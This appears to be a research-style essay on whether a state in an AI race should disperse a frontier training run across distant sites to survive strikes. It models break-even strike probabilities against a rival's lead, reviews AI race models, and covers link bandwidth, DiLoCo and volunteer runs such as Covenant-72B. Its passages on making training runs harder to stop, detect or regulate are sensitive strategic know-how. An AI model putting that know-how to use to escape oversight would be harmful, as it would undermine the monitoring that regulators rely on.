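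The example below uses a mean lead of 122 days, which comes from a comparison of open and closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights others can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. This is only a proxy for the gap between the United States and China. Many leading open models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released one too, and Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service.

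Even this one gap has more than one reasonable estimate. The open models trailed by eight ECI points on average, which would take about seven months to gain at the long-run rate of 14 points a year, not four. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains that scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so the leader rarely has a model with exactly the follower's score. Using the leader's next model above or below that score makes the gap look too long or too short, so scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' scores.

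In deciding whether to disperse training, the front-runner's lead today matters less than its lead after it slows down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) frames a related problem this way. It divides Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. ChinaTalk reports that IFP estimates distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months by which China's smaller supply of compute should hold it back.

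A cautious planner should assume that the lead shrinks by the full delay. Later American models would give Chinese developers less to copy, which might slow them too. If half of a 24-day delay passed on to them, the lead would shrink by only 12 days. But a secret government project would not give its rival a model to copy. Anthropic also says new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

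### The chance of finishing first

Let R(d) be the probability that the state's lead is longer than d days. If only finishing first matters, and a disabling strike means losing the race, the state should disperse when

(1 − qₙ) × R(d) > (1 − q₁) × R(0)

Each side of the comparison is the chance of escaping a disabling strike times the chance of then finishing first. If no strike can disable the dispersed run, qₙ is zero and the break-even probability is 1 − R(d)/R(0).

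Suppose the lead follows a normal distribution with a mean of 122 days and a standard deviation of 91 days. The chance that the lead is above zero is 91.0%, and the chance that it exceeds 24 days is 85.9%. The break-even probability is 1 − 0.859/0.910, or about 6%. If the mean lead is only 30 days, with the same standard deviation, these chances fall to 62.9% and 52.6%, and the break-even probability rises to about 16%.

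All these inputs are illustrative. The mean comes from the open-model proxy, the standard deviation is a guess, and real leads may not follow a bell curve. The table keeps the standard deviation at 91 and varies the rest.

| Expected position | Chance of finishing first without delay or strike | Break-even for a 7-day delay | 24-day delay | 51-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months ahead | 99% | 0.2% | 1% | 3% |
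| 4 months ahead | 91% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 1 month ahead | 63% | 5% | 16% | 35% |
| 1 month behind | 37% | 8% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 months behind | 1% | 19% | 52% | 81% |

Assuming less uncertainty about the lead can either lower or raise the break-even. With a mean lead of 122 days, halving the standard deviation to 45 days lowers the break-even for a 24-day delay from 6% to about 1%, because the lead is almost certainly longer than the delay. With a mean lead of 30 days, the same change raises the break-even from 16% to 26%, because the delay uses up most of a lead the state could otherwise count on.

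The formula overstates the case for dispersal by assuming that a dispersed run can't be disabled. If the run has a 5% chance of being disabled by a strike, the break-even for a 24-day delay rises from 6% to 10% at a mean lead of 122 days. The formula also assumes that a state loses the race if its campus is struck, although the state could rebuild and might still win.

A fuller calculation can allow for recovery after a strike. Suppose a strike delays a campus by 180 days and a dispersed run by 20 days on top of its 24-day penalty. With a mean lead of 122 days, the campus has a 26% chance of finishing first after a strike, and the dispersed run has an 80% chance. The break-even strike probability is about 9%. It rises to about 21% with a mean lead of 30 days, and falls to 2% with the 122-day mean lead and a seven-day penalty.

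### Leaders, close seconds and distant followers

A state with a long lead has the strongest case for dispersal, because it has time to spare. In the table, a 24-day delay lowers a seven-month leader's chance of finishing first by about one percentage point. Many American officials nonetheless talk as if the United States had no time to spare. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that the country is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". A leader is also a likely target, because its success is what the rival fears most.

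But a state that wants time for safety work has to divide its lead between that and dispersal. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American companies to slow down so that safety work can catch up, but he argues in an essay quoted by Qian that the lead over China limits how far they can do so. If a state is 122 days ahead and plans to spend 92 of them on safety testing, it has 30 left, and its break-even for a 24-day dispersal penalty rises from 6% to 16%.

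A delay hurts a state in close second place more. A state one month behind can still finish first if the leader has bad luck, but losing 24 days cuts its chance of winning from 37% to 28%. It should accept a seven-day synchronous penalty even if the risk of a strike is fairly modest, but should accept the larger penalty of DiLoCo with many learners only if it thinks an attack is quite likely.

The bottom row of the table is a poor guide for a distant follower. A state with a 1% chance of winning isn't really deciding how to win, and the tail of a bell curve gives unreliable estimates for such rare events. The state may want to keep a working AI programme in case the leader suffers a setback, or because coming second is still valuable. The expected-delay comparison fits that aim better, and it can favour dispersal. A country under export controls might take a year to replace a campus full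 of chips, which would make a seven-day penalty worthwhile if the probability of a strike exceeds about 2%. But a strike may also be less likely, because a distant follower gives its rival less reason to attack.

If the winner of the race takes nearly everything, a state's chance of finishing first matters most, but if later finishers also do well, the expected delay is more informative. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and its variables include both the capability gap and the size of the winner's advantage.

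### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, which explains why a leader can trade more speed for protection than a team with competitors close behind. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

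Suppose the top two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team does better by overtaking if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes 30% of full precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can take 60%.

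Dispersal resembles safety in this model because both slow development and prevent a catastrophic failure, but the failures hurt different parties. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts every team, so a team that hates its competitors enough will risk one to beat them, whereas a strike hurts mainly its target. Whether a state is overtaken or disabled, its rival ends up in front, so greater enmity makes both outcomes worse by the same amount. If the state cares only about who finishes first, enmity doesn't affect which layout it should choose, though it may well affect the chance of a strike.

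Armstrong and colleagues also found that better information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. Knowing the size of its lead can make a state either more or less willing to disperse. A state that knows its lead is exactly 30 days can safely accept a 24-day delay, but one that knows its lead is 20 days will probably keep the run on one campus and accept the risk.

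The model in *To regulate or not (2019)* includes a closer analogue of a strike. Teams must complete a fixed number of development steps. Unsafe teams move faster but may lose everything they have gained in a personal setback, while safe teams pay a cost and move more slowly. Replacing "unsafe" with "one campus" and "safe" with "dispersed" gives a simple race between two equal states.

Suppose a campus has a 20% chance of being disabled, dispersed runs always survive, and two surviving runs of the same type are equally likely to win. If both states disperse, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If both use one campus, each has a 48% chance, and neither finishes in the other 4% of cases. If only one disperses, its rival wins whenever the rival's campus survives, which is 80% of the time. Each state would be slightly better off if both dispersed than if both concentrated, but each has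 a strong reason to concentrate whatever the other does.

This result assumes that the two states are tied and the slightest loss of speed decides the winner. In this simplified game, a state facing a concentrated rival does better to concentrate too, unless the strike probability exceeds 41%. The thresholds in the table are much lower because real leads are uncertain and a delay of a few days often makes no difference. Still, the game suggests why two closely matched states might both keep vulnerable campuses even though neither wants them.

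### Concentrating the run and dispersing the reserve

A state could keep the speed of training on one campus and still prepare for the campus's loss by sending saved copies of the model elsewhere and keeping a reserve cluster at a distant site. As calculated earlier, a reserve with half the campus's power would finish a 100-day run 50 days late after a strike on day 50. Moving the run would add five days, for a total delay of 55 days rather than 180.

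Such a reserve greatly weakens the case for full dispersal. With a mean lead of 122 days and the same assumptions about recovery, the break-even rises from 2% to about 14% for a seven-day dispersal penalty, and from 9% to about 59% for a 24-day penalty. A state with poor links should usually prefer a reserve to splitting the run, unless the rival can destroy both clusters. A state with excellent links might still disperse, since the penalty is small and the surviving sites can continue at once.

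The reserve has to do useful work until it is needed. A cluster half as powerful as the campus holds a third of the state's chips, and leaving them idle would delay the state by about 92 days at a g of 5. Most of the chips could run experiments and serve customers until an emergency. After a strike, the state would lose that research time, which could delay the next model even if the current one finished. The reserve also needs fast internal connections, since chips scattered among many small sites could serve customers but might be nearly useless for pretraining.

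A state could also compromise by changing its layout as the project advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe (2026)* models a similar choice, in which two competing AI firms each set their speed of development at every date instead of once at the start. The state might pretrain on one campus and then spread reinforcement learning over several sites, because dispersal slows reinforcement learning much less than pretraining. If the campus faces a 10% chance of a strike spread evenly over 100 days, the risk during a 30-day pretraining phase is only about 3%. The risk may not be even, though, because a rival could become more alarmed as the project nears completion. The state would also still need a standby for the cluster that updates the weights.

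Dispersed training can even gain time when a country's chips start out divided. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China to be only three to six months behind despite America's fivefold advantage in compute, and notes that both countries' chips are currently split among many companies and uses. If a government combined two equal clusters at different companies' campuses into one run, it would double the run's compute, gaining about 157 days at a g of 5. If the long link between the campuses wasted 20% of the combined compute, the gain would still be about 107 days. The companies would lose those chips for their own work, and a rival would probably notice.

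A reserve or a switch to several sites is of little use if the staff have never tried it. The state could rehearse by disconnecting the campus from a live run and continuing elsewhere from a saved copy. It could also train across all its sites for a week, which would delay the run by about half a day at a 7% slowdown.

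## How faster links and better algorithms change the tradeoff

If the chips wait during every exchange, a dispersed run slows by

slowdown = (d + V/B) / (H × c)

where d is the propagation delay, V the volume of data, B the bandwidth, H the number of steps between exchanges and c the computing time per step. Larger models raise V and faster clusters shorten c, so both increase the penalty. More fibre raises B, DiLoCo raises H, and compression lowers V, which all reduce it. Adding sites hardly changes this fraction, but it lowers the model's quality if each site trains its own copy.

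### What a longer interval does to the network

Epoch AI assumes that chips sit idle while each gradient crosses the network, so its 10-gigawatt design needs 6 Pbps between neighbouring sites. If the sites exchanged updates a hundredth as often, they would need only a hundredth of the bandwidth, or 60 Tbps, which is about half of what WhiteFiber reported for its two-site link in July. Each exchange would take 18 seconds and happen once every 475 seconds of computing, so the run would still slow by about 4%.

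Sending the data while the chips compute reduces the requirement much further. The table keeps the rest of Epoch AI's design.

| How the sites exchange updates | Bandwidth per link |
|---|---|
| Every step, chips idle | 6,000 Tbps |
| Every step, spread over the whole step | 232 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, chips idle | 60 Tbps |
| Every 100 steps, spread over the whole interval | 2.3 Tbps |
| The same, with 4 bits per number instead of 16 | 0.6 Tbps |

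The second row is a theoretical minimum, since chips can't send a gradient before they have computed it. The last two rows are well within the capacity of existing equipment, even over long distances. Neighbouring sites in the design average about 200 km apart. That is more than twice the length of WhiteFiber's link, but Internet2 already carries 57.6 Tbps over a 300 km link.

The cheapest networks may produce a worse model, though. If all 23 sites trained separately, cancelling the 3.7% rise in loss estimated earlier would take about twice the compute. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a 1.5-fold loss of compute for every eightfold increase in learners, gives 1.8 times. Both estimates probably exaggerate the penalty for a very large model. Grouping the sites into four learners would avoid most of the penalty, but the sites within each group would again need links of hundreds or thousands of terabits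 per second.

### Whether models outgrow the links

Suppose training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion, and each run still takes 100 days. The model then grows about 2.2-fold a year. If batch size rises with the square root of the data, as Epoch AI assumes, each training step becomes about a third shorter every year. The network has to send 2.2 times as much data in two-thirds of the time, so bandwidth must grow about 3.3-fold a year to keep the slowdown constant.

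Mixture-of-experts models could make the requirement rise faster if each token uses a shrinking share of the weights. Epoch AI describes Llama 4 Behemoth as having 2 trillion weights, of which each token uses about one in seven. In Epoch AI's own hypothetical model, each token uses one in 18.

A hundredfold longer interval between exchanges would offset just under four years of this growth, but a developer can make that change only once. Recent projects haven't kept lengthening the interval. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run over the internet, exchanged updates every 100 steps, while the much larger Covenant-72B run exchanged them every 30. Covenant-72B instead compressed its updates much more heavily. Each participant sent an average of 0.007 bits per weight per training step, compared with 0.08 for INTELLECT-1 and 16 for ordinary synchronous training.

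Chip speeds are also rising faster than the speeds of their connections. Researchers from Ohio State University made this point at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. They added that congestion, lost packets and synchronisation can waste much of a link's advertised speed. The growing speed gap affects the equipment inside a site more directly than the fibre between sites, since a state can lay more fibre but can't add ports to a chip it has already bought.

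Epoch AI's smallest site would have 44 Pbps of outgoing capacity across all its racks, and its two links in the ring would use 12. If a new generation of racks computed four times as fast but communicated only twice as fast, a site with the same computing power would have 22 Pbps. After another such generation it would have 11, less than the two links need.

Tom's Hardware gives no growth rate for long-distance capacity. WhiteFiber's link went from 111 Tbps in July to 136 Tbps in October, but one product's upgrade isn't enough to establish a trend. So it is unclear whether long links are keeping up with the 3.3-fold annual growth that synchronous training would need.

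The equipment seems to be improving. Nokia advertises amplifiers that handle 160 fibre pairs in one rack, 40 times as many as older equipment. Epoch AI's ring needs about 120 pairs, so each amplifier station could use one rack instead of 30. Companies are also willing to pay for fibre. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, says Microsoft alone has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. That is over 20 times Epoch AI's cost estimate for its whole network, though the deals presumably cover many other uses.

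Nokia also says hollow-core fibre, in which light travels mostly through air, cuts propagation delay by 30%. This would save Epoch AI's run only about four hours in 100 days. It would save nearly three days if the batch had to stay at DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, because the steps would be much shorter.

Better software can help without making exchanges less frequent. Li and colleagues built a program that searches for the best way to divide a model among buildings and schedule its traffic. In their tests and simulations, it sped up training by as much as 65% over Meta's production configuration. They considered only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, because changing it would make the model harder for engineers to tune and debug. Meta's next step is to link regions more than 200 km apart, and this preference suggests it will try to do so without DiLoCo.

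### Training over the public internet

Volunteer projects have gone furthest in training with little bandwidth. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as Grok 4. The compute used by volunteer projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculated that volunteer projects would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but didn't expect them to find enough chips this decade.

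To estimate how far volunteer training runs could grow, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool people's computers. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, was fast enough to complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for a gigawatt AI site capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concluded from these comparisons that volunteer runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as they did at the time, and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years.

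The last figure looks too high. At 20-fold a year, growth of 50 to 5,000 times takes 1.3 to 2.8 years. Epoch AI may have used the fourfold rate at which volunteers gain on the frontier instead of the 20-fold rate. At 20-fold, volunteer runs would reach their ceiling with about a twentieth of the frontier's compute, even in the best case, which makes Epoch AI's doubts about catching up more convincing.

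The runs of 2026 have also fallen behind the trend. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each contributing at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the run took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI had already estimated for the largest runs of 2025, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³. Another 20-fold increase from the top of that range would have meant a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026.

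| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 times |
| Pluralis-13B | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 100,000 times |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | Over 700,000 times |

Pluralis-8B is the 40-day run on 330 contributed machines described earlier. Pluralis-13B followed in September, but Pluralis' *What is Agora?* calls it a systems test. Orion-100B was also a test. Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the run's 48 chips in five American data centres trained at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. That figure seems to leave out the time spent synchronising weights, which took up 18% of the run. Including it would lower the speed to about 53%. The run used so little training data that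 it provides almost no evidence about model quality.

During Covenant-72B's training, participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It kept the remainder and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes weren't lost. This cut each exchange by a factor of 146 compared with sending every change at 32 bits. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, which left the chips working 94.5% of the time.

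They give the participants' download speed as 500 megabits per second, which doesn't fit that timing. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The timing would make sense at 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. The discrepancy matters for people training at home, but a state with a 1-terabit-per-second link could transfer the same updates in about a third of a second.

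### What a state could do better

These projects give a lower bound on the speed a state could achieve with its own fibre. Covenant-72B needed a system to score each update and reject bad ones, because its participants might cheat. A state owns its sites and could give them matching chips and links thousands of times as fast, so it could compress updates less and exchange them more often.

The lower bound doesn't apply to scale, because keeping 160 chips busy is much easier than coordinating the 3.7 million in Epoch AI's design. The two large 2026 runs that processed enough data to be informative also both trained dense models. Volunteers supplied only some of the machines in Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on the company's own machines, which supplied about 30% of the computing power, and added more of them in the middle.

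In the same project's tests on a model with a billion weights, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the contributions reached an exchange, and recovered once the team removed the failing machines. With eight equal sites, one unresponsive site leaves 87.5% of the contributions and two leave 75%. A state's software should therefore drop unresponsive sites quickly instead of repeatedly waiting for them.

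### Whether the quality penalty keeps shrinking

In the DiLoCo scaling study, the quality penalty shrank as models grew and then levelled off, possibly because of untuned settings. The volunteer runs can't show whether the penalty keeps shrinking at larger sizes, although Covenant-72B is seven times as large as the study's largest model.

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained centrally on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). As Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, the models used different data and training recipes, and Covenant-72B may have benefited from better data. Its scores make a disastrous loss of quality from dispersed training unlikely, but they don't rule out a loss that would take 20% or 30% more compute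 to make up.

Avraham and colleagues made a closer comparison for Pluralis-8B, using a central run with the same compression. The central run reached a slightly lower loss but covered fewer than half as many steps. The difference in loss therefore measures the effect of unreliable machines and missed exchanges, but not any harm from compression.

Developers could get better evidence by comparing pairs of runs with the same model, data and total compute, one synchronised at every step and the other split among four or eight learners. They would need to tune both methods and repeat the comparison at several model sizes, including with mixture-of-experts models. They would also need to repeat some runs to measure how much the loss varies by chance, because with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a penalty equivalent to 5% of compute changes the loss by only 0.24%.

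A state could do this, since a pair of runs with 100 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.5% of Grok 4's compute. Tuning would multiply that figure, but probably not beyond what a government planning a 10-gigawatt run could supply. If the penalty kept falling as models grew from 10 to 30 to 100 billion weights, the case for DiLoCo at the frontier would be much stronger.

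The state could then test DiLoCo on the frontier model itself. Halfway through a synchronous run, it could copy the model, train the copy with DiLoCo for a few days, and compare it with the original once both have trained on the same number of tokens. This would reveal a large penalty at full scale, though it might miss harm that builds up over months.

### When the penalty is close to zero

As the training penalty falls, even a small risk of attack can justify dispersal on speed alone. In the earlier example, dispersal saved 160 days after a strike, so a seven-day penalty was worthwhile if the chance of a strike exceeded about 4%. With a one-day penalty, the threshold falls to 0.6%. At that point, the other drawbacks of dispersal matter more than link quality.

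Dispersal would still add construction costs even if exchanges between sites took no time. In the earlier near-worst-case estimate, building at 23 scattered sites could cost $18 billion more than building in the cheapest market. A state with a fixed budget of $240 billion for buildings and chips could then afford about 7% less computing power. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that sets the state back about 16 days, a longer delay than a good synchronous network would cause.

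Theft could matter just as much. By the earlier estimate, the annual risk of theft rises from 2% with one site to about 15% with eight. If a theft erased a 122-day lead, that increase would mean losing about 16 more days a year on average. Dispersal saves 160 days after a strike, so it would be worthwhile only if the annual chance of a strike exceeded about 10%. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a state with excellent links should spend more on security before buying more bandwidth.

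Better algorithms may help here too. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B split the model's layers among distant machines, so no contributor needed a full copy, and compressed the traffic between machines by 100 and 64 times respectively. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of compression with Covenant-72B's method, with a modest penalty, in models of up to a billion weights. A state with eight sites could keep two copies of a model, each split among four sites. A thief would have to break into at least four sites to get the whole model, but a rival that knew the layout could stop the run by destroying both sites that held the same part. The state would then have to restore that part from a copy saved elsewhere.

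Low-bandwidth training also affects a rival's chance to strike early. A state that needs petabit links has to spend years laying fibre, which gives a worried rival time to attack before the network is ready. If 2 Tbps is enough, the state might need far less time to connect its existing data centres. The rival would then have a shorter window to strike and less warning, since no special fibre route would reveal which sites were training together.

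Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI assume that frontier training needs either a few giant data centres or large ones joined by dedicated fibre. Easier dispersal would weaken that assumption, but it would not make a frontier run invisible. Sites of several hundred megawatts are still easy to see, and a state that hid its chips in thousands of small sites would probably get a worse model. Epoch AI's rule of thumb implies that 10,000 learners would need six times the compute of a single site.

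Both states would gain the option to disperse, because researchers have published most of these methods, including the Chinese system Di-PS. If dispersal slows neither side, it leaves the lead unchanged and makes both runs harder to stop. It may still help one side more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's in November 2026. With good enough links, 14 sites of that size could train together like one Colossus 2, so a country whose chips are spread over smaller sites has more to gain from linking them, though it would still need to obtain the chips.
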